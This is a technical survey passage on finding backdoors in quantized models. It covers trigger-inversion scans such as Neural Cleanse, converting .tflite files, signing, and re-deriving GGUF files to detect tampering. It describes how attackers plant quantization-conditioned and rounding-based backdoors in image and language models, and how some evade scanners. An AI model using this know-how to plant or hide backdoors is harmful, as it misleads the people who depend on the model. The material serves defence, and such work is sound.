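In PyTorch, the estimator takes one line of code. The copy computes x + (round(x) − x) and excludes the part in brackets from the gradient. For x = 123.4, the forward pass gives 123.4 + (123 − 123.4) = 123, while the backward pass differentiates only the first x, which gives a slope of 1. Activations beyond the allowed range need separate treatment. With a range of 0 to 2.55, both 2.7 and 2.9 become 2.55, so the average slope there is 0, which is the value many implementations use.

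*Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (Yin, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) points out that a straight-through estimator does not compute the gradient of the loss, so it is not obvious why following its result should reduce the loss. The paper proves that it does on average if the estimator is well chosen, for a network with two linear layers, activations of 0 or 1 and normally distributed inputs. More elaborate estimators may not be worth the trouble, because *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise* (Schoenbauer, Moro and colleagues, 2024) proves that many of them train a network in almost the same way as the straight-through estimator once the user adjusts the learning rate and starting weights.

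Both proofs are about training weights, so neither guarantees that a trigger search will succeed. But if the search finds a suspicious pattern, the checker can test it by adding it to clean images and running them through the original integer model, which requires only forward passes. If the model assigns nearly all of them to one class, the pattern works on that model, even if the gradients used to find it were approximate.

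### When the copy and the file disagree

Zhou and colleagues compared .tflite models with their PyTorch copies on 100 random inputs. They divided the average difference between the outputs by the range of the copy's outputs. For example, if the .tflite model returns 4.3, 1.1 and −0.7 and the copy returns 4.32, 1.08 and −0.71, the average difference is 0.017 and the copy's outputs span 5.03, so the scaled difference is 0.0033. Most copies had a scaled difference below 0.001, and some were between 0.001 and 0.08. They consider a copy unreliable if its scaled difference is above 0.1.

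Random inputs look nothing like photographs, so the test should include real images too. Zhou and colleagues also compared the accuracy of nine image classifiers with that of their copies on real images. Eight copies had accuracy within half a percentage point of the original's, and the ninth, which recognises cassava diseases, was 1.36 points less accurate.

Larger errors tend to have one of a few causes:

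| What the comparison shows | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Some channels are wrong by a constant factor | The copy uses one scale for a layer that has one per output channel | Use each channel's own scale |
| The copy has negative activations where the original has none | The file combines a layer with a ReLU, which sets negative values to 0, and the copy leaves out the ReLU | Add the ReLU |
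| A layer's values are shifted or stretched although its weights are correct | The converter had already folded a normalization layer into the weights, and the copy normalizes again | Remove the extra layer |
| The outputs seem unrelated to the inputs | TensorFlow Lite puts an image's colour channels last, and PyTorch expects them first | Reorder the arrays |
| Conversion stops, or large errors begin at one operation | The framework has no matching operation | Write an equivalent and test it separately |

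Suppose two channels have scales of 0.005 and 0.0005. A stored value of 100 means 0.5 in the first and 0.05 in the second, so using 0.005 for both makes every weight in the second channel ten times too large. To find where an error starts, the checker can edit a spare copy of the quantized file to output an earlier layer's values, then compare them with the same layer's values in the rebuilt copy.

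Some differences do not need fixing. Zhou and colleagues traced differences of 0.001 to 0.01 to operations that convert between integers and floating point. Image resizing caused differences of up to 0.05 because TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch fill in new pixels differently.

Some formats are much harder to convert, such as the machine code that the TVM compiler generates from a network for a particular device. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, explains that TVM merges layers and obscures the original operations, so ordinary converters fail. The REDLC tool uses machine learning to recover a trainable model from the compiled code.

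### How many real models can be converted

Zhou and colleagues searched 173,905 Android apps and extracted 244 .tflite models. Using two existing converters, one from TensorFlow to ONNX and one from ONNX to PyTorch, they converted only 16 of the models. They then wrote REOM, a tool that repairs the ONNX version before the conversion to PyTorch, which raised the total to 226, or 92.6 per cent.

The most common problem, found in 156 models, was extra structure that PyTorch could not handle, such as an operation that dequantizes a layer's weights each time the network runs. REOM dequantizes the weights once, stores the floating-point results and deletes the operation. In addition, 100 models, including some of those 156, used operations for which PyTorch has no differentiable version. REOM replaces each one with a combination of basic operations. For example, it replaces the operation that quantizes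 activations with a division by the scale, an addition of the zero point and a clip to the allowed range. Because this formula has no rounding, REOM's copies are plain copies in the sense used above, and gradients can pass through them without an estimator.

All 18 failures came from custom or outdated operations. For these, REOM looks for a supported operation with a similar name and accepts it if the outputs differ by no more than 0.1. This let 6 of 24 models convert. With a limit of 100, all 24 would convert, but the copies might not behave like the originals, so a conversion that finishes without an error does not prove that the copy is faithful.

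Zhou and colleagues tested whether the copies' gradients are useful, though they did not scan for backdoors. They used gradients from nine copies to alter images slightly, then gave the images to the original .tflite models. With the largest alterations they tried, at least 96 per cent of the images fooled each original. When they instead made the images with a similar model from the internet, fine-tuned for the same task, only 2 to 41 per cent fooled the originals. An alteration that changes the copy's answer therefore usually changes the integer model's answer too, and trigger inversion relies on this.

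### What Neural Cleanse finds on quantized models

Ma and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on quantization-conditioned backdoors. To make one, they first trained a floating-point network with an ordinary backdoor, using a 6 × 6 white square as the trigger. They then trained it further on images that had the trigger but the correct labels, which removed the backdoor from the floating-point network. During this stage, they kept the scales fixed and let each weight move by at most half a quantization step, so that it would still round to the same integer. Quantization therefore restored the backdoored weights.

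They did this for three networks on three datasets, including the MNIST handwritten digits. The table gives attack success rates in per cent and Neural Cleanse's anomaly index before and after quantization to int8. An index above 2 counts as a detection.

| Dataset and network | Success rate, floating point | Success rate, int8 | Index, floating point | Index, int8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, VGG-16 | 1.04 | 99.26 | 1.66 | 2.72 |
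| MNIST, ResNet-18 | 0.24 | 100.00 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| MNIST, ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 99.96 | 56.9 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.81 | 99.35 | 1.07 | 3.21 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.63 | 99.71 | 1.16 | 3.11 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.50 | 99.78 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 0.41 | 98.79 | 1.13 | 1.01 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 0.25 | 99.84 | 1.73 | 3.25 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-50 | 0.27 | 99.52 | 1.42 | 1.09 |

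Four of the nine quantized models in the table have an index above 2. The paper's text also gives four, but lists them as VGG-16 on MNIST and GTSRB, and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Only VGG-16 on MNIST is among the four in the table. The table is probably right, because Ma and colleagues also write that Neural Cleanse fails on ResNet-50. They state that they ran ABS on emulated floating-point copies, and presumably did the same with Neural Cleanse, since a .tflite file provides no gradients. In a further test with PyTorch Mobile, PyTorch's earlier framework for phones, Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor in both int8 versions of a VGG-16 network, with indices of 2.57 and 3.32.

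Quantization does not explain all five misses. Ma and colleagues also scanned the floating-point networks from the first stage of the attack, when the backdoor was still active. Neural Cleanse already missed it in ResNet-18 on MNIST (0.87) and ResNet-50 on GTSRB (1.24). For VGG-16 on GTSRB, the index fell from 3.23 in floating point to 1.01 after quantization. This suggests that quantization made the backdoor harder to detect, but Neural Cleanse is so erratic that a single pair of scores is weak evidence. The 56.9 in the table is a false alarm, because the backdoor was inactive in that network and the scan flagged classes 4 and 8 when the attacker's class was 0.

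The anomaly index can also fail to flag a trigger that the search has found. In some of the failed scans, the recovered pattern still looked like the white square. Checkers should look at the recovered patterns and try the smallest ones on the integer file, even when no class exceeds the threshold.

Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *TRGE*, kept the rounding in the model instead of rebuilding a floating-point copy. They argue that trigger inversion fails on quantized models mainly because rounding blocks the gradient in the backward pass. Their method estimates the gradient through the rounding, and they report that it detects backdoors in quantized models trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

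Chen and colleagues, whose attack plants a backdoor through the choice of rounding alone, scanned nine of their quantized image classifiers with Neural Cleanse. It detected seven, with index scores from 2.24 to 2.65, above the threshold of 2. It missed two ViT networks, which scored 1.94 and 1.78. In a ten-class example, the smallest pattern for the attacker's class had a size of 8.97, while those for the other nine classes ranged from 19.56 to 45.63. The original floating-point models were clean, so only a scan of the quantized weights could have found these backdoors.

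The margins were thin, and Chen and colleagues showed that an attacker can eliminate them. In one variant of the attack, they added images with a slightly distorted trigger and taught the network to classify these normally. The backdoor then works only very close to the exact trigger, so a gradient search is less likely to find it. All nine models scored below 2 (the highest was 1.86), as did all nine in a second variant.

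Searching for a trigger is harder in text than in images because words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed by small amounts. DBS, a scanner that adapts trigger inversion to language models, failed to identify the triggers that Chen and colleagues planted in BERT. In one test the trigger consisted of Chinese words, and DBS returned "wedstrijd directed". Anyone who dequantizes a GGUF language model to scan it should expect this difficulty as well as any caused by quantization.

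### Is the obstacle in the tools or the mathematics?

Chen and colleagues write that most defences are "not directly applicable" to integer models because current tools do not directly support gradients for them. Their scans show that this is mainly a limitation of the tools. They define a quantized weight as the integer multiplied by its scale, which is an ordinary floating-point number, and they ran Neural Cleanse on the result. Missing backward functions, unsupported operations and slow inference are software problems, and REOM and the emulator by Ma and colleagues largely solve them for .tflite files.

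Rounded activations have a slope of zero, which gives a scan no useful gradient. A checker can leave out the rounding or use the straight-through estimator, but either way the gradient is approximate, which may make scans less reliable. *Nearest is Not Dearest* states that conventional defences are often less effective on quantized models, and the VGG-16 result on GTSRB is consistent with that. Neural Cleanse's detections on quantized models show that such defences can still be applied to them.

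### Why source-specific backdoors still pass

A source-specific backdoor works only on inputs from a class the attacker chose. Ma and colleagues built one into a ResNet-18 network for CIFAR-10. The trigger sent images of class 1 to class 0. To keep it from affecting the other classes, they also trained the network on correctly labelled images from those classes with the trigger added. After quantization, the attack worked on 97.50 per cent of class 1 images. Neural Cleanse gave the model an index of 0.96.

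Neural Cleanse failed here because it accepts only a pattern that sends more than 99 per cent of the clean images to the target class. If those images come equally from the nine other classes, the real trigger works on about one in nine of them. The search therefore rejects the trigger and enlarges the mask until another pattern meets the threshold. That pattern is about as large as the one for a clean class, so no class stands out. The gradients did not cause the failure, since the floating-point version with an active backdoor, where the gradients are exact, scored almost the same, at 0.97.

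Searching separately for each pair of source and target classes would address this, but it takes far longer. Ten classes need 90 searches instead of 10. The face-recognition network with 1,283 people would need about 1.6 million searches, which would take one graphics card about nine months at 14.6 seconds each. UMD, a scanner designed for backdoors with arbitrary source classes, also looks for suspicious pairs. It found the right pairs in only four of Chen and colleagues' nine models, even though those backdoors worked on images of any class.

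Other triggers also break the assumption that there is one small pattern to find. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), Neural Cleanse can miss triggers that affect the whole image, such as a blended-in second picture or a warp. FeatureRE searches the network's internal activations instead of the pixels, and UNICORN searches both. A floating-point copy gives these newer scanners the activations and gradients they need. The attack by Wei and colleagues uses a different, nearly invisible pattern for each image, so Neural Cleanse has no single pattern to recover.

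## Checking the file against a trusted original

A checker who has a trusted original often does not need a scanner, because comparing two files requires no gradients or test inputs. The comparison is harder when the original is the floating-point model from which the file was quantized, because the checker must first quantize that model exactly as the producer did.

### Hashing the file and its tensors

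A cryptographic hash is a short number that a program computes from every byte of a file. The widely used SHA-256 hash is always 256 bits long. If someone changes the stored 4 in the earlier example to a 3, the file gets a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. The checker computes the received file's hash and compares it with the one the producer published.

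The published hash has to arrive by a route the attacker does not control, since anyone who can replace a file on a download page can probably replace the hash beside it. A hash the checker saved earlier avoids this problem, but as Nesbitt points out in *Signing is for the bad days* (2026), it shows only that the bytes have not changed since then, and they may have been wrong from the start. If the producer published no hash, a lookup service may help, such as the one described in *gguf index*, which takes a GGUF file's SHA-256 and lists the known public repositories and revisions that contain the same file. A match shows where the file came from, though the uploader may still be dishonest.

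A hash of the whole file shows whether it differs from the original, but not where. The llama.cpp program *llama-gguf-hash* hashes each tensor (an array of weights) and all the tensors together, leaving out the metadata. The checker runs it on the trusted file with the option `--sha256`, saves the output as a manifest, and runs it on the received file with `--check`. If 334 tensors match and one does not, the checker can tell which layer to examine. By default, the program uses xxh64, a fast hash for catching accidental errors during development. It does not protect against deliberate forgery, so the manifest should contain SHA-256 values.

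In a GGUF file, these hashes cover the scales as well as the integers, because each block of weights contains its own scale. A .tflite file stores scales and zero points separately from the integers, so a similar tool for .tflite has to hash all three. Otherwise, an attacker could rescale a whole channel without changing any hash.

Hashing only the tensors is convenient when a publisher has just corrected a description in the metadata, but it misses changes to metadata that affects what the model does. Liu and Tsai mention two attacks from 2026 that put a backdoor in the chat template, the metadata that arranges the user's message before the model processes it. These attacks leave the weights unchanged, so every tensor hash matches. It is safest to hash the whole file first and compare tensor hashes only if the file hash doesn't match. If all the tensors match, the checker should compare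 the metadata entry by entry. A new author name is harmless, but a new chat template or tokenizer (the part that splits text into units for the model) needs an explanation.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature protects against an attacker who replaces the published hash. The producer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The attacker cannot sign a different hash as the producer without the private key.

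A model often consists of several files, so the producer signs a list of their hashes. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues describe the usual format in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025). OpenSSF is an industry foundation for open-source software security. The signature is a separate file that works with any model format, including .tflite and GGUF. To verify it, the checker confirms that the signature belongs to the expected signer, hashes the files on disk and compares each hash with the list. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, says the best time to do this is just before loading the model. Detecting changes made in memory after loading requires checks that run during operation.

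CoSAI distinguishes integrity claims, in which a signer attests that a model has a certain hash, from provenance claims, in which the signer attests that it came from a certain process with certain inputs. For example, a signer could make a provenance claim that a 4-bit file came from a particular set of 16-bit weights. CoSAI wants producers to sign every derived model, including quantized ones.

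Both kinds of claim are only as trustworthy as the signer. A dishonest quantizer can sign a backdoored file or a false account of how it was made. Automatic records of the build process are harder to fake, but they don't help if the attacker controls the process. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes how attackers compromised Ultralytics, a computer vision package, in December 2024. The first malicious releases came from the project's own release system and had valid provenance records. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a stolen access token, and those releases had no provenance records. This difference helped investigators tell the two batches apart, but the records would not have warned users about the first batch.

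The gap between signer and source is smaller when the organisation that trained a model also converts it. IBM converts its Granite language models to GGUF in an automated process, according to IBM's *gguf*. If IBM signed such a file, the signature would at least come from the organisation that trained the model.

### Model signing in 2026

If a private key leaks, a thief can sign anything in the owner's name. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, avoids long-lived keys, and its *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how this works for models. The signer logs in with an email account or through an automated training system, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties this identity to a new key. The signer signs the model and discards the key. A public log records the event, so a company can notice if someone signs a model in its name. A user can verify the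 signature years later, because the log shows that the signer made it while the certificate was valid.

The checker has to state which identity to expect, because anyone with an email account can produce a valid Sigstore signature. The command in IBM's *Signature verification* includes the IBM address used to sign the Granite models. The OMS format also accepts ordinary certificates. NVIDIA uses these, and it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* distinguishes the signatures from the checksums that its software compares automatically after a download. The signatures let a customer confirm independently that the files came from NVIDIA.

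Other adoption is more tentative. IBM calls model signing experimental and warns that changes may break existing setups. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the software library behind these commands, is labelled "alpha". Red Hat released its own version as a technology preview in April 2026, according to PyPI's *recent updates for rh-model-signing*. Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has worked with OpenSSF on a prototype that automatically signs models as people upload them.

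Sigstore has had a serious flaw. *No, not RSA-2048*, published by the security company Chainguard on 3 December 2026, explains that Sigstore accepted a degenerate public key, for which one fixed signature is valid for every message. An attacker who stole a single login token could obtain a certificate for that key. A weakness in how Sigstore handled timestamps then let the attacker keep signing new files after the ten minutes had passed. Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November, and the maintainers released fixes the same day, including one for Python. The model-signing library uses Sigstore's Python code, so a checker should update both before trusting a signature.

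None of this links a quantized file to its parent. Maruseac and colleagues list richer metadata as future work, and Sigstore also describes trusted provenance for machine learning as future work. Sharif's proposal for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, would chain signed records from the training data to the model's output. According to Liu and Tsai, the proposal includes hashes of the source weights, the quantized file and the quantization program. But a checker on another computer cannot work out from a program's hash how to build an equivalent program. To test whether the integers come from the parent, the checker has to recompute them.

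### Quantizing the parent again

For a GGUF file, re-derivation goes like this:

1. Obtain the parent weights and check their hash or signature. The parent is usually a 16-bit GGUF file that the quantizer converted from the model provider's original.
2. Obtain the recipe, which gives the number type of each tensor. The header of the received file lists these types.
3. Obtain the calibration data. In llama.cpp this is the importance matrix, or imatrix, a file of statistics that shows which weights matter most when the model processes sample text. The quantizer uses it to decide which rounding errors to avoid.
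4. Recreate the build environment: the llama.cpp release, the compiler, the type of processor and the floating-point settings.
5. Quantize the parent and compare the result with the received file, tensor by tensor. A hash of the whole file may differ for an innocent reason, because llama.cpp writes the imatrix's location on the local disk into the metadata.

If every tensor matches, the quantizer made no changes beyond honest quantization, which rules out manipulated rounding of the kind Chen and colleagues used. The match is valid even if the checker found the environment by trial and error, because honest quantization with a wrongly guessed setting would not reproduce an attacker's edits. It is also valid if the recipe comes from the suspect file. An attacker can choose an unusual mixture of number types, but once the types are fixed, the parent and the other inputs determine the integers.

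A mismatch is harder to interpret. It can mean tampering, or that the checker used the wrong compiler.

Liu and Tsai studied only GGUF, but the same approach should work for .tflite. A checker without the calibration set should still be able to reproduce the weight integers, because calibration determines only the activation scales. The biases depend on those scales, but the checker can take the scales from the file. This leaves the activation scales unverified.

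### What 198 popular repositories disclose

In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Two contained no GGUF weights, and the other 198 came from 61 publishers. For each of the 198, they chose one file, read its header and searched the model card, the page describing the model. They checked whether someone could find the parent weights, the imatrix if the publisher had used one, the version of the quantization program and the build environment.

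None of the 198 met all the conditions. The build environment was missing every time, partly because the GGUF format has no field for it. Nineteen model cards named the llama.cpp release and one gave some build options, but none named the compiler, the processor type or the floating-point setting that turned out to matter.

The zero therefore reflects poor record-keeping and does not mean that the files are impossible to reproduce. In 148 repositories, the only obstacle was the missing record of the version and environment. That figure is generous because it accepts the public weights of the declared base model as the parent even when the publisher fine-tuned the model afterwards. If the repository itself must include a full-precision GGUF file, the number of repositories with obtainable sources falls to 111. The environment also matters less for some files. Liu and Tsai showed that it can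 change the output of formats that search for the best scale, which 154 of the 198 files use, but they did not show this for the formats used by the other 44.

They then tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories. All four belong to one publisher, who discloses more than most by listing the llama.cpp release on the cards and including a full-precision parent and the imatrix in the repositories. The table gives the number of tensors that matched exactly. "Card only" means they used llama.cpp's standard recipe for the type listed on the card. Most PCs have x86 processors, while recent Macs and most phones have arm64. Contraction is the missing floating-point setting.

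| File | Tensors | x86, card only | x86, actual recipe | arm64, actual recipe | arm64, actual recipe, contraction off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q4_K_M | 441 | 341 | 441 | 252 | 441 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
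| Qwen3.5-4B, Q8_0 | 441 | 393 | 441 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q8_0 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q4_K_M | 339 | 170 | 170 | 141 | 141 |

With the card alone, only one of the eight files matched. Adding the recipe and the contraction setting raised this to seven on x86 and five on arm64. The card did not give the recipe, because "Q4_K_M" names a standard mixture of number types and the publisher had stored some tensors more precisely than that mixture specifies. Liu and Tsai repeated the test with all 23 available quantized versions of the 0.8B model. All 23 matched with the actual recipe, but none did with the card alone. For a Granite model from the same publisher, using the recipe raised the number of matching tensors from 263 to all 363.

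The two Q8_0 files that failed on arm64 each differed in one tensor. That tensor contains blocks of all-zero weights, and the two types of processor handle the resulting division of zero by zero differently, so the stored codes differ but dequantize to the same values. A checker can therefore clear a mismatch like this by dequantizing both versions and comparing the values.

The last file in the table is more worrying because none of the six setups that Liu and Tsai tried reproduced it. The file was made with an older llama.cpp release, which adapts its quantization code to the machine that compiles it. There is no reason to suspect this file, but re-deriving it cannot show that it is untampered. For a smaller model from the same release, four honest attempts gave three different outputs, none of which matched the published file.

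Seven out of eight is encouraging, but it comes from a single helpful publisher. Liu and Tsai did not measure how often a checker would succeed across the other repositories.

### How a fused multiply-add changes the scales

Many calculations multiply two numbers and add a third. A processor can do this in two steps, rounding after each, or in one fused multiply-add, which rounds only at the end. In contraction, the compiler replaces the two steps with the fused version. The results usually differ only in the last digit, but that difference can change which scale a k-quant's search picks as best when two are almost equally good.

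In a simplified example with arithmetic that keeps three significant digits, the error of scale A is 1.13 × 1.13 − 1.27, and the error of scale B is 0.008 either way.

| | Two steps | Fused |
|---|---|---|
| 1.13 × 1.13 | 1.2769, rounded to 1.28 | 1.2769, not rounded |
| Error of scale A | 0.01 | 0.0069 |
| Error of scale B | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Scale chosen | B | A |

Suppose that A is 0.005 and B is 0.0052. The weight of 0.018 from the earlier example is 3.6 steps of A, so the fused version stores it as 4. It is 3.46 steps of B, so the two-step version stores it as 3. The files therefore have different hashes, even though both programs followed the rules.

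Liu and Tsai observed this pattern when they quantized one 1.5-billion-parameter model on both types of processor without an imatrix. The metadata was identical. The scales had the highest rate of differing bytes, about 1.2 in 1,000, and these differences spread to the 4-bit codes. Three of the four formats they tested gave different files, while Q8_0, which does not search for a scale, gave identical files.

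The compiler option `-ffp-contract=off` prevents the compiler from using the fused version. The standard x86 build in this test already used two steps, because it targets older processors without a fused instruction. On arm64, the compiler fuses by default. With this option set, all four formats gave identical files on both machines. According to *Resolve #883*, a code change by the mobile-telephone standards body 3GPP, the same option solved a similar problem in an unrelated project. Apple's compiler had started to fuse operations by default, and a program's output on ARM Macs was no longer bit-exact.

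Turning contraction off has almost no effect on quality. Liu and Tsai compared perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and got 10.750 with contraction off and 10.744 with it on, a difference within the margin of error. A proposal to turn it off by default in llama.cpp, opened in July 2026, was still pending in September. Even if the developers adopt it, publishers will need to record the release they used, and files made before the change will still depend on their original build.

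### Why the checker needs the original calibration file

The publisher of the Qwen3.5-0.8B files links to the text used to make the imatrix, so Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce the imatrix from the same text, model and llama.cpp release. The new file had the same 186 entries, each covering the same number of text units. But the importance values did not match exactly in any entry, typically differing by about 0.0055 per cent.

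Despite this seemingly negligible difference, 141 of the 335 tensors no longer matched when they quantized the model with their own imatrix. The importance values weight the errors in the search for a scale, so a tiny change in them can alter which of two nearly tied scales is chosen, as a fused operation can.

Liu and Tsai computed the imatrix on two processors and got slightly different values, neither of which matched the publisher's. Turning off floating-point contraction did not help. An imatrix is a sum over a great many activations, and the result depends on the order in which the computer adds them, because a + (b + c) need not equal (a + b) + c in floating-point arithmetic (*Reproducible floating-point results*). Liu and Tsai suspect that the publisher computed the file in a way they did not test. The publisher therefore has to supply the imatrix and sign its hash.

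If a checker accepts the publisher's imatrix, a dishonest quantizer could manipulate it to steer the rounding, and the result would still pass re-derivation. Liu and Tsai leave this threat outside their method. A checker could compute a second imatrix to test whether the publisher's is plausible. If honest versions differ by a few thousandths of a per cent, as they did here, a difference of several per cent would be suspicious. Nobody seems to have tested how much harm an attacker could do within the normal variation.

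Liu and Tsai propose that quantizers sign a list of their inputs: the recipe, the environment, the metadata, and the hashes of the parent and the imatrix. Independent volunteers could then repeat the quantization and publish their results in a public log, so that ordinary users would not have to repeat it themselves. This kind of check can work on a large scale for ordinary software, where over 96 per cent of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, come out identical when rebuilt. The tool ggufpacker already records the inputs for GGUF files and repeats the quantization on several machines.

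### The cost of checking only a sample

Re-deriving a large model takes time, so a checker might test only a random sample of its blocks. This works well only if the attacker changed many blocks.

Suppose that 10 blocks out of a million are altered and the checker re-derives 26 per cent of the file. Each altered block has a 74 per cent chance of being missed. The chance of missing all ten is 0.74^10, or about 0.05, so the checker has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the checker re-derived only 1 per cent of the file, that chance would be less than 10 per cent. The table shows how much of the file a checker has to test for a 95 per cent chance of finding an altered block.

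| Altered blocks in a million | Blocks to check | Share of the file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950,000 | 95% |
| 10 | 259,000 | 26% |
| 100 | 29,500 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.3% |

Liu and Tsai changed a model's answer to a chosen question by editing one row of its embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each word or part of a word. In that model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a row has 1,536 weights and fills six superblocks of 256 weights each. A checker would have to sample about 39 per cent of the file to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

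Sampling also saves less than it seems to, because the checker needs trusted parent weights for each sampled block. If the provider published a single hash for the whole parent, the checker has to download all of it to verify any part, which is about 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters. The checker may as well then re-derive the whole file.

### Backdoors that are already in the parent

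Re-derivation cannot expose a backdoor that is already in the parent, including the quantization-conditioned kind that Egashira and colleagues built. A signature on the parent does not help if the signer is the attacker or did not know about the backdoor.

A match still narrows the search, because any problem with the weights must come from the parent or the calibration file. The checker should then scan a floating-point copy of the quantized weights, as described in the previous section.

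EFRAP, the defence that changes how weights are rounded, conflicts with re-derivation. A model protected with it will not match a standard quantization of its parent, so to a checker it looks like a file that a dishonest quantizer has altered. Whoever applied the defence would have to publish that step too, in enough detail for others to repeat it exactly.

If the file does not fully match the original, the checker can only measure how far the weights differ. Liu and Tsai found that edits to up to 0.2 per cent of the weights could be mistaken for legitimate variation between builds.

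## Measuring weight differences when no exact match is possible

Re-derivation sometimes gives a copy that differs from the received file in some tensors, and the checker may never find the build environment that would remove the difference. The copy is still useful because untampered builds differ only slightly from one another. The checker can measure how far the received file is from the copy and judge whether an untampered build could differ by that much.

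### Subtracting one file from the other

1. Read both headers and confirm that the files use the same number type for each tensor.
2. Dequantize both files.
3. Subtract each reference weight from the received weight in the same position.
4. Divide each difference by the standard deviation of the tensor's weights. It is safest to take this from the reference, which the attacker cannot change.
5. Compute the tail share, which is the share of weights that differ by more than 0.1 standard deviations in either direction. Do this for each tensor and for the whole model.
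6. Note the maximum, the largest single difference in the model.
7. Compute the same figures for several pairs of honest copies built in different environments. The received file is suspicious if its figures are higher.

Comparing the stored codes directly is misleading when the scales differ. Suppose an untampered build quantizes the four weights from the first worked example with a scale of 0.0052 instead of 0.005, and the tensor's standard deviation is 0.16.

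| Original weight | Code and value, scale 0.005 | Code and value, scale 0.0052 | Difference | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.635 | 127, 0.635 | 122, 0.6344 | 0.0006 | 0.004 |
| −0.312 | −62, −0.310 | −60, −0.312 | 0.0020 | 0.013 |
| 0.018 | 4, 0.020 | 3, 0.0156 | 0.0044 | 0.028 |
| −0.0012 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first code changes by 5 but the weight hardly moves. The third code changes by only 1, yet that weight moves the most.

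Dividing weight differences by the standard deviation of the tensor's weights makes them comparable across tensors. A change of 0.01 is large in a tensor whose weights mostly lie within 0.02 of zero, but negligible in one whose weights typically have magnitudes around 0.5.

### How far honest copies differ

Liu and Tsai tested this procedure on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They quantized it to Q4_K, the main 4-bit k-quant, with two untampered builds of the same llama.cpp release, one with floating-point contraction and one without. Only 0.22 per cent of the weights differed, by a median of 0.014 standard deviations. In the 5-bit version, 0.056 per cent differed, by a median of 0.0017 standard deviations.

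By contrast, changing a randomly chosen Q4_K code by one step moved the weight by a median of about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly 20 times the figure for untampered weights. A rough calculation gives the same result. If weights follow a normal distribution, the largest and smallest in a block of 32 are typically about four standard deviations apart. The 4-bit codes divide that range into 15 steps, so each step is about 4/15, or 0.27, standard deviations.

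Even without tampering, some weights change by more than a tiny amount, because a slightly different scale sometimes moves a weight to the next code. About 0.018 per cent of all weights, or one in twelve of those that differed, moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations. A checker has to distinguish tampering from these changes.

### Many small edits and a few large ones

The tail share depends on the number of edits, so it rises noticeably when there are many. In a model with a billion weights, a million edits of 0.27 standard deviations each can together raise it by up to 0.1 percentage points. A single edit, however large, adds a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

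The maximum difference, by contrast, can reveal a change to a single weight among more than a billion. In the Q4_K comparisons, it never exceeded 2.36 standard deviations between honest copies. When Liu and Tsai moved one randomly chosen weight to the farthest value its code allowed, the maximum rose to between 2.40 and 2.52. With five such edits, it was at least 2.57. However, 2.40 is so close to 2.36 that one more honest copy with an unusually large difference could close the gap.

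An attack on an unquantized model shows why the tail share is not enough. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, planted a backdoor in Phi-2, a language model with 2.78 billion parameters, by changing about 0.0002 per cent of them. These roughly 5,600 weights are far too few to stand out in a tail share that is 0.018 per cent even without tampering. A comparison with the clean model still revealed a large outlier. Tanveer's outlier score differs from Liu and Tsai's maximum, but both depend on the size of a change rather than the number of changes.

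### The smallest share of edits that a checker can detect

The detection floor is the smallest share of edited weights that the tail share reveals. To find it, Liu and Tsai took honest rebuilds, moved randomly chosen codes by one step, and compared the tail shares of the tampered and honest tensors. They counted a share of edits as detectable if, in each of five random trials, a tampered tensor had a higher tail share than an honest one at least 99 per cent of the time. The table gives the results for a checker who knows which two builds are involved.

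| Format | Median one-step edit, in standard deviations | Honest weights above 0.1 | Detection floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4_K | 0.27 | 0.018% | 0.02% |
| Q5_K | 0.13 | at most 0.002% | 0.005% |
| Q6_K | 0.06 | at most 0.002% | 0.05% |

Q5_K has a lower floor than Q4_K because its honest copies are more alike. Q6_K copies are also very alike, but Q6_K has the highest floor of the three because most one-step edits in that format are smaller than 0.1 standard deviations and so are left out of the tail share.

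A checker usually doesn't know which build made the file, and some honest builds differ much more than others. For Q4_K, Liu and Tsai found these shares of weights above 0.1 standard deviations:

| Honest files compared | Share above 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Two arm64 builds, contraction on and off | 0.018% |
| Two arm64 builds, with an imatrix | 0.034% |
| An x86 build tuned to its own processor, and the reference | 0.13–0.19% |
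| A publisher's file and a rebuild from the same release | 0.13% |

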